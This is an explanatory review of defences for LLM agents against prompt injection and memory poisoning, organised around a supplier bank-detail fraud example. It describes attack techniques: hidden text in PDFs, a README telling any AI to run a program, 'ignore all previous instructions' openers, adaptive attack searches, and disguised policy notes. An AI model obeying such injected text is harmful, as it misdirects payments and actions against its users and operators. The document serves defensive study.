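# Security controls for LLM agents by stage: incoming data, stored knowledge and long-term operation

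## How an agent takes in, stores and reuses information

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model uses tools, such as email, a web browser or a code runner, to carry out tasks. To do this, it has to read text that strangers wrote, including web pages, messages, attachments and the output of other software. Much of that text is gone when the task ends, but some stays in a shared document store or the agent's own notes and can affect what the agent does weeks later. Research has so far concentrated on what happens within the task. *Toward Secure LLM Agents* (Ling, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 papers and found that prompt injection (smuggling instructions into a model's input) and the hijacking of tool use still dominate the field, while the corruption of stored state is becoming a central concern.

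An LLM agent that handles purchasing for a manufacturing firm might have a mailbox, a PDF reader, a memory and a tool that makes bank payments. In March it receives a PDF that appears to come from a regular supplier and gives new bank details, which are false. The agent reads the PDF and stores the account number in its memory as a fact about the supplier. In April an employee asks it to pay the supplier's latest invoice, and the agent sends the money to the wrong account.

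### From the mailbox to the context window

Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model receives text and produces text. When its output is a tool call, the surrounding software runs it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a tool call as naming an operation, such as reading a file, sending an email or transferring funds, and supplying the parameters. The software then appends the result to the text so far, and the model continues. The sequence of calls depends on what earlier calls returned, so it is not fixed in advance.

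The context window is the text a model can process at one time. It holds the operator's instructions, the user's request, the conversation and every tool result, all as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Ingestion happens when outside content enters this window or one of the agent's stores. For example, when a supplier emails a PDF, the mail tool fetches the attachment, a parser turns it into plain text, and the software appends that text to the context. Parsing often removes information a human reader would use to judge a document, such as the letterhead or the fact that one line was white text on a white page.

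*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a paper on agents that run computer infrastructure, lists the return of tool results to the model first among the agents' security-relevant properties, before open-ended tool choice and memory that outlasts a session. Data from any tool can influence which tool the agent calls next. In an agent with a PDF reader and a payment tool, for example, the PDF reader's output reaches the same model that controls the payment tool, so the reader is less harmless than it looks on a list of permissions.

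### Why a model has no boundary between instructions and data

Databases that take commands in the language SQL long had a similar problem, because attackers could type commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname. Parameterised queries fixed this by passing the surname in a slot that the database never interprets as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no such slot. A model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it, and developers try to add the distinction between instruction and data afterwards. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the agent's user or operator hides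 instructions in content the agent reads. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix it as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

A more formal version of the argument comes from Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. A model begins by converting each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and it uses one conversion table for the whole input. The word "pay" therefore gets the same vector in the operator's instructions as in the supplier's PDF, and nothing in the vector records which of them it came from. Now suppose an observer must guess, from the model's internal representation of some text, whether the source was trusted or untrusted, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

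error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the two never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, one guess in a hundred is wrong. Perfect recovery of the source needs a TV of exactly 1.

Instructions and documents share a vocabulary, so their initial vectors clearly overlap. In the deeper layers, the model has already combined each token with its position and its neighbours, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of deriving it. Training might push TV close to 1, which would leave almost no overlap. The result therefore explains why the model itself can't provide a guarantee, but it doesn't estimate how often attacks work. By design, it also doesn't cover systems in which a program outside the model authorises tool calls or memory writes.

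The purchasing agent's PDF could also mislead it without containing an instruction. If the PDF states a false account number, the agent can correctly treat the number as data and still use it, so even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop the error. Obeying hostile text and accepting false information are separate failures, and a control built for one may do nothing to prevent the other.

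### Knowledge bases, memory and compaction

Once the session ends the context window is gone, and anything that survives has to survive in a store.

A knowledge base is a store of documents, usually shared by many users, that the agent searches for answers. Typically, the software splits each document into passages and computes an embedding for each one, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. Passages with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The software also embeds each incoming question, finds the passages closest to it and adds them to the context before the model answers. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Some systems search by keyword or through a graph of linked facts, or combine these methods. Closeness between embeddings measures relevance but doesn't measure truth, so a passage with the wrong account number is about as close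 to the query "supplier's bank details" as a passage with the right one.

Long-term memory is what the agent stores in one session and can use in later ones. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test suite for attacks on such memory, runs each session as a cycle. The agent starts with a fresh context window, and the software places retrieved memories ahead of the task. After the session, the software assembles a record of the request, the model's messages, the tool calls and their results, and the final response. The memory system then extracts, rewrites, merges or links that material in its own way. *MemoryDojo* leaves retrieved memories out of the record because otherwise each session would copy old entries into new ones. The record does include tool results, so it contains the text of the supplier's PDF alongside the employee's request.

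Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTWARD*, describe agents with a simpler form of memory, which write preferences and rules into ordinary workspace files. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), agents with long-term memory currently tend to retain every interaction. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, argue that longer context windows will not solve the memory problem. A window's contents do not carry over between sessions by themselves, so it cannot replace long-term memory and does not pose the same risk across sessions.

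Storing a claim can also make it look more authoritative. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) ranks the usual sources of authority from developer to operator to user, with the environment, meaning everything the agent reads from outside, in last place. Chu argues that most agents trust the environment far more than this ranking warrants. Memory can make this worse. The account number that was a claim in an attachment in March is, by April, an entry in the agent's own records, and unless the software recorded its source, it looks the same as something the finance director typed. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) observes that a stored preference can silently set the default arguments of a tool call. A stored account number can set the destination of the next payment in the same way.

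Compaction is a less obvious way that information gets stored. When a conversation nears the limit of the context window, the software asks the model for a summary and restarts from that. In its coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic has the model keep design decisions and unresolved bugs and discard redundant tool outputs. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance shows only later, and recommends clearing old tool results as one of the safest, lightest forms. This is reasonable advice for keeping an agent on task, but it can make fraud harder to trace. If the cleared result was a PDF that led the model to remark that a supplier had changed banks, the context keeps the remark but loses the PDF, unless the software logged a copy elsewhere.

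### Where an attack is planted, where it persists and where it does harm

In the purchasing case, the attacker planted the false details in a PDF that arrived through the mailbox in March. The details persisted in a memory entry, and perhaps also in a compaction summary or in a copy of the PDF that someone indexed in the company's knowledge base. They did harm at the payment tool in April. Small changes to the case show why it is useful to distinguish where information enters, where it persists and where it does harm. If the agent had paid on the afternoon the PDF arrived, there would be nothing to clean out of memory. If the document had reached only the shared knowledge base, deleting the agent's own notes would not remove the false details, and every other agent that searches the same store would be exposed. If an honest clerk at the supplier had mistyped the number, the bad entry and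 the lost payment would be the same, even without an attacker.

Chu classifies attacks by the gap between planting and harm, which can fall within a single call to the model, within one session or across sessions. In the fourth class, which sessions do not bound, the harm either builds up slowly with no distinct hostile item behind it or lies dormant in the model's weights until a trigger occurs. The purchasing case stretches across sessions, which Chu explains is difficult for defenders because the planting looks like a normal memory write, the harm begins with a normal memory read, and no single session contains evidence of both. Lin and colleagues describe the same chain for a manipulated web page that an agent summarises into memory and retrieves weeks later to choose its tools.

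Chu's survey of 116 papers, which runs to April 2026, found no benchmark covering attacks that cross sessions. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) notes that well-known test suites such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent plant an attack and measure its effect within the same session. Its own suite, MPBench, scores the write into memory and the later retrieval separately. A complete evaluation would also measure how often the agent acts on what it retrieved, because an attack can be stored successfully and still fail at that step.

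### How published models divide the lifecycle

Researchers have cut this path into stages in several ways, and the cuts differ mainly because they follow different objects.

Lin and colleagues divide the life of a memory entry into six phases: Write, Store, Retrieve, Execute, Share & Propagate, and Forget & Rollback. Zhang and colleagues divide the running of an agent into initialization, input, memory, decision and execution, and attach a layer of protection to each. The agent loads its plugins and settings during initialization, so their scheme covers malicious plugins, which Lin and colleagues' phases leave out. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, cover the model itself, from the collection of training data to its retirement, in 32 stages: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and twelve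 for the application. They start a new stage wherever there is a material change in who could attack, what is exposed to them, or how they could reach it.

The purchasing case falls across the three schemes as follows.

| Step | Lin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Batzolis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF enters the context | Start of Write | Input | Input Validation, Inference |
| Account number goes into memory | Write, Store | Memory | Vector Store (nearest fit) |
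| Number returns in April | Retrieve | Memory, Decision | Retrieval |
| Agent makes the payment | Execute | Decision, Execution | Agency and Permission Control |
| Staff remove the bad entry | Forget & Rollback | No stage of its own | No stage of its own |

A model with more stages does not always fit agents better. The 32-stage model separates the signing of a model file from its packaging, which matters to model distributors, but it has no stage for notes that an agent writes to itself. Batzolis and colleagues name complexity as its most fundamental limitation. The scheme has 53 units when its operational and governance parts are included, and they suggest that organisations adopt it in tiers. Ding and colleagues cover only stored state, in a ten-step loop from observing to rolling back. *Understanding Stage-Wise Utility-Risk Trade-offs in LLM Agent Memory* (2026) uses three functional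 stages, including writing, which determines what is stored, and management, which transforms or reconciles it.

### Three stages, by what a defender can inspect

A coarse division into ingestion, stored knowledge and long-term operation is enough for choosing and placing controls. Each stage begins where the available evidence changes, so the division shows what each kind of check has to work with. It leaves out training and plugin loading. An agent's memory also belongs to both of the last two stages, because it is a searchable store and affects later behaviour.

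At ingestion, a defender can inspect a single item, which for the PDF means its text (including any hidden text), its sender and how it arrived. A check at this stage can stop the item before it affects anything else. However, the defender cannot know what the agent will later use the item for, and nothing in the document itself shows that the account number is false.

A defender can compare stored entries with one another and find problems that might be missed when inspecting each entry alone. For example, the memory may hold two account numbers for one supplier, or the knowledge base may hold a dozen near-identical passages that all arrived on the same day. The defender can also see which entries came from outside and which have no recorded source, provided that someone recorded sources when the entries were added. Lin and colleagues therefore conclude that a system must record sources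 and versions at the time of storage, because later stages cannot reconstruct them.

During long-term operation, the defender can observe the agent's behaviour over time, including which accounts it pays, how often it asks for approval and how its choices compare with those of three months ago. Some failures are visible only at this stage. Lin and colleagues note that a cluster of slightly biased memories can shift an agent's behaviour well before any single entry would trigger a safety classifier, and Chu expects that catching the slowest kinds of drift (a gradual change away from an approved baseline) takes monitoring across hundreds of sessions. The evidence also comes late. A first payment to an unfamiliar account stands out in the agent's history, but if the check runs on completed payments, the money has already left. The history would look the same if the supplier really had changed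 banks, so investigators have to check the memory entry and, if a copy still exists, the PDF.

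## Filters on incoming content

A filter at ingestion checks one item at a time, such as an email, a web page or a tool result, before the agent's model reads it. It then passes the item on, blocks it, attaches a warning or removes part of it. Filters do very well against the stock attacks in public test suites, but the same filters mostly fail when an attacker keeps rewriting an attack until it works.

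### How hostile text arrives

*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) mentions white text on a white page as a way to hide an injection from human readers. Tiny fonts, text outside the page margins and web page elements that the stylesheet hides have the same effect. Unicode, the standard list of characters that computers use, also includes characters with no visible shape.

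Files also carry text that people rarely see, such as the author field, comments, tracked changes, speaker notes and image descriptions for screen readers. The parser determines whether any of this text reaches the model. Images can also contain words, which a model that accepts images can read but a filter that inspects only text will miss.

Attackers often don't need to hide malicious instructions, because the agent may be the only reader. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways attackers can reach an agent, gives the example of a user who asks a coding assistant to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a visible instruction to one project's README, the introductory file that comes with the code, telling any AI to download and run a program. The user may never see the instruction because the assistant reads the file for them.

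Tool descriptions are a less obvious route for malicious instructions. The agent's software gives the model a short description of each tool, written by the tool's publisher. *VIGIL* (2026) uses an LLM to filter these descriptions, keeping the tool's basic function and the documentation of parameters, return values and errors. It deletes commands, recommendations and prohibitions, along with claims that another tool is locked or that this one is the only route to the data. Rules this broad are workable because a tool description has one narrow purpose, but they would delete much of the legitimate content of a supplier's email.

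### Cleaning the format

The simplest filters remove comments, metadata and invisible characters from a file without interpreting the text. A more careful version also renders each page as an image, runs character recognition on it and compares the result with the text the parser extracted. It drops or flags any words that appear only in the parser's text, because a human reader would not have seen them.

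Harmless files also produce mismatches. Collapsed sections of a web page, hidden spreadsheet columns and image descriptions contain text that doesn't appear in a screenshot, and character recognition makes mistakes. The test suites in this section insert the attack directly as text, so their results don't show how many attacks format cleaning would stop. In the purchasing case, format cleaning would catch a hidden line in the supplier's PDF but not the false account number, which the attacker had no reason to hide.

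### Small classifiers

A prompt-injection classifier scores a passage of text, and the software flags anything above a threshold. Most are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a family of small language models that label text instead of writing it. These classifiers are fast enough to run on everything an agent reads. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) measured about 15 milliseconds per input for their own classifier and nearly eight seconds for GPT-4o doing the same job.

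Li and Liu found that classifiers often react to single words. They compared word frequencies in attacks and ordinary text to find words typical of attacks, such as "ignore". They then built a test set called NotInject from 339 harmless sentences containing these words. For example, a programmer might ask whether she can ignore a warning in her code. PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, flagged 99% of the sentences as attacks, and one from the company Protect AI flagged 43%.

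To reduce this in InjecGuard, Li and Liu fed the trained classifier every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They then had an LLM write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens and retrained the classifier from scratch. InjecGuard appears to be an earlier name for the classifier that later papers call PIGuard. It flagged 13% of NotInject, and on other public test sets it caught 77% of attacks and flagged 14% of harmless inputs. That is a large improvement, but a company would soon switch off a filter that blocked one in seven harmless emails.

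More recent tests show the same dependence on wording. Wang and colleagues ran PromptGuard 2, Meta's newer version, on InjecAgent, a test suite that plants attacks in simulated tool results. With a GPT-4o agent, attacks that opened with a demand to ignore all previous instructions succeeded 39% of the time without the filter and 0.1% with it. Attacks that stated only the malicious request succeeded 34% of the time with or without the filter.

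The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. In *CommandSans*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2025) tested a recent detector that halts the agent whenever it flags something. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 attack cases. The detector stopped every attack, but even with no attacker present, it reduced the share of tasks the GPT-4o agent completed from 69% to 7%.

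Published rates can also differ sharply for the same detector. DataSentinel asks a model deliberately made easy to hijack to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model doesn't return the key, the text has probably hijacked it. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) measured a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for DataSentinel on AgentDojo, but it missed 49% of the contaminated items. Wang and colleagues also used AgentDojo and found that DataSentinel cut completed tasks from 81% to 37%, which they blame on false alarms. The two teams used different agent models and perhaps different settings, but it is hard to see how both accounts can be typical. An operator would have to measure the rate on its own documents.

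### A second LLM as a guard

PromptArmor, proposed by Shi and colleagues, uses an ordinary LLM to check whether an item contains a prompt injection and, if it does, to copy out the injected words. The software then finds those words in the item, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes them. The agent continues with the rest.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the guard, PromptArmor flagged 0.56% of clean tool results and missed 0.13% of contaminated ones. With GPT-4o, the rates were 0.07% and 0.23%. Protect AI's classifier flagged 28% of the clean results and missed 22% of the contaminated ones in the same test. GPT-4.1 makes a good guard even though attackers hijacked an undefended GPT-4.1 agent in 55% of cases. Shi and colleagues' explanation is that a model can be vulnerable to an instruction and still recognise it when prompted to look for one.

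The guard has to be a capable model. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of the attacks until Shi and colleagues gave it a definition of "prompt injection". It then missed 16% but flagged 11% of the clean results. The smallest open Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, flagged 63% of clean results. When allowed to reason before answering, it instead missed 76% of attacks. The 32-billion-parameter version did about as well as GPT-4.1.

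Wang and colleagues tried PromptArmor on other tests. The code wasn't public, so they wrote their own version with a reworded prompt. On InjecAgent, 11% of the plainly worded attacks still got through to a GPT-4o agent. They also used PromptArmor to protect a small Llama model on SEP, which tests whether a model carries out an instruction buried in data. Attacks that added a fake answer to the user's question, so that the injected request looked like the next turn of the conversation, succeeded 44% of the time with PromptArmor and 95% of the time without any defence. The reworded prompt may explain some of the gap between these results and the error rates below 1% on AgentDojo, but those rates still may not carry over to other tests.

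### Sanitisers that remove only the instructions

A sanitiser can delete parts of an item without deciding whether the whole item is hostile. CommandSans, from Das and colleagues, labels each token by whether it belongs to an instruction to an AI, then deletes those that do and keeps instructions to people. If an email asks John to post his application and then tells his email assistant to forward his bank statements, CommandSans removes only the part about the bank statements. The labelling model is small and can't follow instructions, so an attacker can't give it orders. Das and colleagues trained the basic version on ordinary instruction data that GPT-4 had marked up, with no examples of attacks.

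On AgentDojo, a version of the filter with additional training on synthetic attacks cut the success rate of one strong attack from 35% to 3.5% with a GPT-4o agent, and from 16% to 0.8% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents completed roughly as many tasks as before. But on BIPIA, a suite that hides varied instructions in emails, tables, web text and code, this version let 27% of attacks through, compared with 14% for the basic version.

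DataFilter, from Wang and colleagues, is a larger model, with eight billion parameters, that rewrites the item. It takes the user's request and the untrusted data, and is meant to return the same data without the injection. It needs the request because harmless data can also contain instructions. An email headed "TODOs for the week", for example, is full of commands, and an agent that has to summarise it needs them all. When Wang and colleagues trained a filter without showing it the request, it blocked every attack on AgentDojo by deleting anything that looked like an instruction, including the harmless ones.

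Early versions of the generative model failed to copy text faithfully: they invented an ending after removing an injection, or repeated themselves endlessly. To fix this, Wang and colleagues added training examples that stop abruptly and a special token to mark the end of the data. For structured tool results, their software filters each field separately and reassembles the record, because filtering the whole record sometimes broke the format. With a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo, DataFilter kept the success rate of every attack type at or below 1.2%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 81% to 79%. It added less than 0.6 seconds per task.

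A sanitiser's mistakes do less harm than blocking an item, but they are harder to notice. On SEP, text cleaned by CommandSans matched the attack-free original exactly in 82% of cases. In the rest, CommandSans left in part of the injection or removed some legitimate text. *PARSE* (2026) suggests that such a tagger could confuse the "shall" of a contract with an injected command, but does not test this hypothesis. If that happened to a supplier's contract, the agent would work from a version with a clause missing, and nobody would get an alert.

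### What happens when the attacker adapts

Most of the success rates so far come from static attacks, which were written before the filter existed or without trying to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) argues that such tests are nearly worthless as evidence of security. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, four of them filters: PIGuard, PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor.

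The attack on the filters was an automated search. An LLM writes several candidate injections, and the software runs each one against the filtered agent. A second LLM scores from 1 to 10 how close each candidate came to achieving the attacker's goal. The search keeps the promising candidates and prompts the first LLM for improved versions, for up to 800 attempts per case. The attacker also sees whether the filter flagged a candidate and with what confidence. The test cases were 80 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, all from AgentDojo.

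These results use Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The DataFilter and PromptArmor rows come from Wang and colleagues, who published results that one of the *Attacker Moves Second* researchers supplied. Wang and colleagues' baseline figures match the Gemini rows.

| Filter | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
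| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |
| PromptArmor | not given | 93% | 66% |
| DataFilter | not given | 83% | 76% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it in place. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep even this partial resistance if it were tuned to an acceptable false-alarm rate. Still, adding PIGuard to the Gemini agent raised the median length of a successful attack search from 13 attempts to 46.

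The choice of agent model mattered about as much as the choice of filter. Without a filter, GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack, but 75% of adaptive attacks succeeded against it, close to the figure for Gemini with PIGuard. With PIGuard, the figure for GPT-5 Mini fell to 49%, the lowest rate for any filter. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may resist better, but GPT-5 Mini's results show that resisting every static attack is weak evidence that a model will resist adaptive ones.

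Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, which covered other kinds of defence as well as filters. At least one participant succeeded in every one of these scenarios, and the automated search succeeded in 69% of them.

Many of the successful attack texts look like routine office messages. In one, the attacker claimed that a new company policy required the agent to log calendar changes by deleting a certain file. Out of context, such a note contains nothing hostile. A filter that flagged it would also flag many genuine procedural notes, so retraining on more attacks won't easily fix this. Nasr and colleagues found that stacking several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

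Wang and colleagues call this set-up "an unrealistic but useful worst-case scenario". A fraudster who emails one PDF to a manufacturing firm doesn't see the filter's confidence score or get 46 tries. However, PIGuard, PromptGuard and Protect AI's detector are all publicly available, so an attacker can practise on a copy of the agent and send only the version that worked. How often that version then works on the real agent would depend on how closely the copy matches it.

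The defences' developers had run their own adaptive tests, in which far fewer attacks succeeded. Shi and colleagues used an automated tool that generates and refines attack templates, and reported that 0.34% of attacks succeeded against PromptArmor. The stronger search later reached 93%. Wang and colleagues wrote attacks by hand that addressed DataFilter directly and asked it to pass the injection along. At most 1% of these worked, compared with 83% for the search. They report the 83% figure in their own paper and say that DataFilter can't stop attacks of this strength, but still recommend it as a practical measure for the short and medium term. *PISmith* (2026) has since built a reinforcement-learning attacker for the same purpose and includes PromptArmor, DataFilter and PIGuard among its targets.

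Das and colleagues tested CommandSans, which was not among the 12 defences, by inviting expert attackers to beat it. They gave the attackers the source code but not the trained weights, and showed them which parts of each email the filter had removed. The attackers succeeded in 2.8% of submissions, compared with 34% without the defence. Most of the successful attacks broke up key words with punctuation, and retraining stopped these attacks. One attacker succeeded by rephrasing the command as a third party's compliance rules, and Das and colleagues accept this as a limitation of the method.

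The 2.8% isn't comparable with the figures in the table because it is the share of individual attempts that worked, while the search counts as successful if any of up to 800 attempts works. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of working, an attacker who sent 50 emails would have a 76% chance of getting at least one through.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents take in 100,000 documents a day and 10 of them are hostile. The filter detects 90% of hostile documents and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 hostile documents and about 1,000 of the 99,990 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is

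9 ÷ (9 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%

or about one alert in 112. The filter isn't especially bad. Hostile documents are so rare that even a small error rate on the harmless ones swamps them. A better detection rate barely helps, because catching all 10 would still leave the same 1,000 false alarms.

For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one harmless document in 11,000. The 0.07% that Shi and colleagues measured for GPT-4o as a guard would give about 70 false alarms a day alongside 10 real ones, which a security team could handle, if the rate held on the company's own mail. It would also be hard to show that a filter's rate is below 0.009%. For 95% confidence, a tester would need to run about 33,000 harmless documents without a single false alarm, and NotInject has only 339.

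False alarms also add up within a task. If an agent reads 20 items per task, and each has an independent 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, about 18% of its tasks will have at least one. If every alarm stops the agent, those tasks fail unnecessarily.

Automatic blocking makes sense only where false alarms are very rare or the item is easy to do without, such as one search result among many. With quarantine, the software holds the item until a person has reviewed it. At two minutes each, 1,009 alerts take about 34 hours to review, which is more than four people can do in a working day. Reviewers who see 111 false alarms for each real one will also probably start dismissing alerts without checking them. Quarantine becomes practical if the company reserves it for items that are about to have lasting or serious effects. The purchasing agent could read a flagged PDF to answer a question about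 delivery dates, but a person would have to approve the PDF before the agent saved new bank details from it.

Labelling a suspect item disrupts the agent's work least, because the item still goes through and a false alarm does little harm. However, the label has to reach something that can enforce it. If the software only adds a warning to the context window, the warning sits in the same token sequence as the attack, and the model may not follow it. A program outside the model can do better by refusing payments that rely on flagged material. Information-flow systems such as CaMeL and FIDES enforce this kind of restriction based on where data came from, rather than on a filter's classification of the text.

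Even with these error rates, filters are worth running. Nasr and colleagues beat all four but still recommend detectors as a low-overhead way to stop unsophisticated attacks. However, having a filter in place does not justify giving an agent more powerful tools.

### False statements

The PDF in the purchasing case contains a false account number but no command. CommandSans would leave the PDF unchanged by design, since nothing in it addresses an AI. DataFilter is supposed to keep whatever is relevant to the user's request, and the account number is the most relevant part of the document for an employee who wants to pay an invoice. A guard model would find no injected task.

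A better filter of the same kind wouldn't help, because real suppliers also change banks and announce it in much the same words. If fraudulent and genuine notices look alike apart from the digits, a filter that sees only the text must flag both at the same rate, so flagging 90% of the frauds means flagging 90% of the genuine notices too. In the formula from Pant and colleagues, the total variation distance between the two kinds of notice is then 0 and the lowest possible error is one half, the same as tossing a coin.

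Many attacks are hard to classify as either an order or a false statement. The note about logging calendar changes and the command that an attacker recast as compliance rules both work because the agent believes something untrue about company policy. *PARSE* considers attacks written in the ordinary language of a profession, with none of the usual signs of an injection. It reports no known tests of whether instruction taggers such as CommandSans can catch them. BIPIA shows a similar gap with code. CommandSans correctly removed the malicious instructions but left the malicious code that came with them, and the attack success rate fell only from 35.5% to 35%.

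An attacker who can't get an instruction past a filter can try a false claim instead, which may work just as well. For example, a PDF that appears to come from a supplier might contain a false account number. To catch it, someone has to compare the number with information from outside the document, such as by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had. Software can at least check whether the PDF really came from the supplier.

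## Checking and recording where data came from

People use "provenance" for three different jobs. The first is checking whether a PDF really came from the supplier, which happens once, when the PDF arrives. The second is recording what the agent does with the PDF afterwards, so that an auditor can trace April's payment back to it. The third is enforcing rules based on origin, such as refusing to pay an account number that came from an email. A company can do any of these without the others, so even a complete record of what the agent did with the PDF would not have stopped the payment.

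### Proving origin on arrival

The simplest check is an allow-list of senders or websites whose content the agent may read. It needs a reliable way to identify the sender, because anyone can type a supplier's address into the From line of an email. Under a scheme called DMARC, the receiving mail server checks that the domain in the From line matches one authenticated for the message. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives sender addresses checked this way as an example of data an agent could reasonably trust. DMARC checks only the domain, and a fraudster who registers a lookalike domain can pass it, so the allow-list has to catch the difference in spelling.

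A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing one digit of an account number in the file produces a completely different hash, so if the supplier reads out the original hash by phone, the company can confirm that nobody altered the file. A hash that arrives in the same email as the PDF can't confirm this, since whoever altered the PDF could have computed a new one.

Digital signatures let a company check files from a supplier without phoning the supplier about each one. The supplier keeps a private key and gives the company a matching public key once, by a route the company trusts. The supplier's software uses the private key to sign a hash of each file. The company's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone changed the file or signed it with a different key. Content credentials, which follow an open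 standard called C2PA, use the same method to sign a record stored inside a media file. The record describes who or what made the file and how it was edited. Software that re-saves a file often drops this record, so a missing credential is only weak evidence of tampering.

A signature covers the exact bytes of a file. Once a parser has turned a PDF into plain text, the signature no longer matches what the agent sees. The software therefore has to check the signature before parsing the file, then attach the result to the text as a label.

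A valid signature shows that someone with the supplier's key signed this exact file, but it doesn't show that the account number is right. If an honest clerk mistypes the number, the signature is still valid. If a fraudster has broken into the supplier's mailbox, the email passes both DMARC and the allow-list, and the PDF may also pass the signature check if the key is on the same computer. Systems that enforce rules by origin have the same gap. For example, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) excludes malicious instructions in trusted sources from its threat model.

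### Recording what happened to the data

PROV is a standard for lineage records from W3C, the organisation that sets web standards. According to W3C's *PROV Primer*, these records describe the things, people and processes involved in producing a piece of data. They contain entities (such as files), activities (such as parsing) and agents, which in PROV means the people or software responsible. Links state which activity used or generated which entity.

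In the purchasing case, the PDF is an entity. Parsing used the PDF and generated text, a memory write used that text and generated an entry, and April's payment used that entry. An investigator can follow these links back from the payment to the PDF, or forward from the PDF to everything else that depended on it.

*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends standard PROV with specific terms for prompts and model calls. Its record links each use of a tool to the model calls that informed it, and each model call to its prompt, response, model and settings. Developers mark each tool function with one line of code, and a wrapper around the model captures the prompts and responses.

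The team demonstrated PROV-AGENT on a workflow that mimics the control of a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An LLM chooses a control decision for each printed layer, and each decision feeds into the next, so an early mistake can spread through the whole part. The team could use the record to answer five kinds of question, including where a wrong value came from and which later decisions it affected. The preliminary evaluation demonstrates these queries but does not measure how often a record is incomplete.

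Such a record also doesn't show which passages shaped a response. If a prompt contained 30 passages, the record links the response to all 30. Someone also has to write the record, and the documentation for prov, a Python library for PROV records, describes provenance as one party's account, which another party's account may contradict. Lin and colleagues list five governance requirements for agent memory, including a record that survives summarising and merging.

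### How FIDES attaches and carries trust labels

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, uses labels to decide what a program may do with data. It suits agents because it doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* recommends assuming that a prompt injection or a model's mistake can trigger any action the agent can take for its user. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey, similarly concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content.

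FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, works as follows:

1. When a tool returns data, software around the tool labels each field as trusted or untrusted. A separate label lists who may read it.
2. When a model produces output, the software gives it the combined label of everything in the model's context. Trusted and untrusted together make untrusted. If Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document and Bea, Carl and Dev another, only Bea and Carl may read text that draws on both.
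3. Before each tool call, a program outside the model checks the labels against a policy. An action with consequences, such as a payment, must come from a trusted context. A message may go only to people who are allowed to read its contents.

With these steps alone, one untrusted email would make the whole context untrusted, and the agent couldn't make another payment in that session. FIDES therefore replaces each untrusted value with the name of a variable. The planner, the model that chooses the tool calls, sees only the name. It can pass the variable to a tool, and the software fills in the value.

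Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The planner asks a second, quarantined LLM, which has no tools, to write the summary. The software puts the result in another variable, and the planner sends that variable to the colleague. A malicious email could make the summary wrong or empty, but it couldn't change the recipient. The planner can also read a variable's contents, which makes the context untrusted from then on.

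Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced that FIDES was available in the company's Agent Framework.

### How CaMeL fixes the plan in advance

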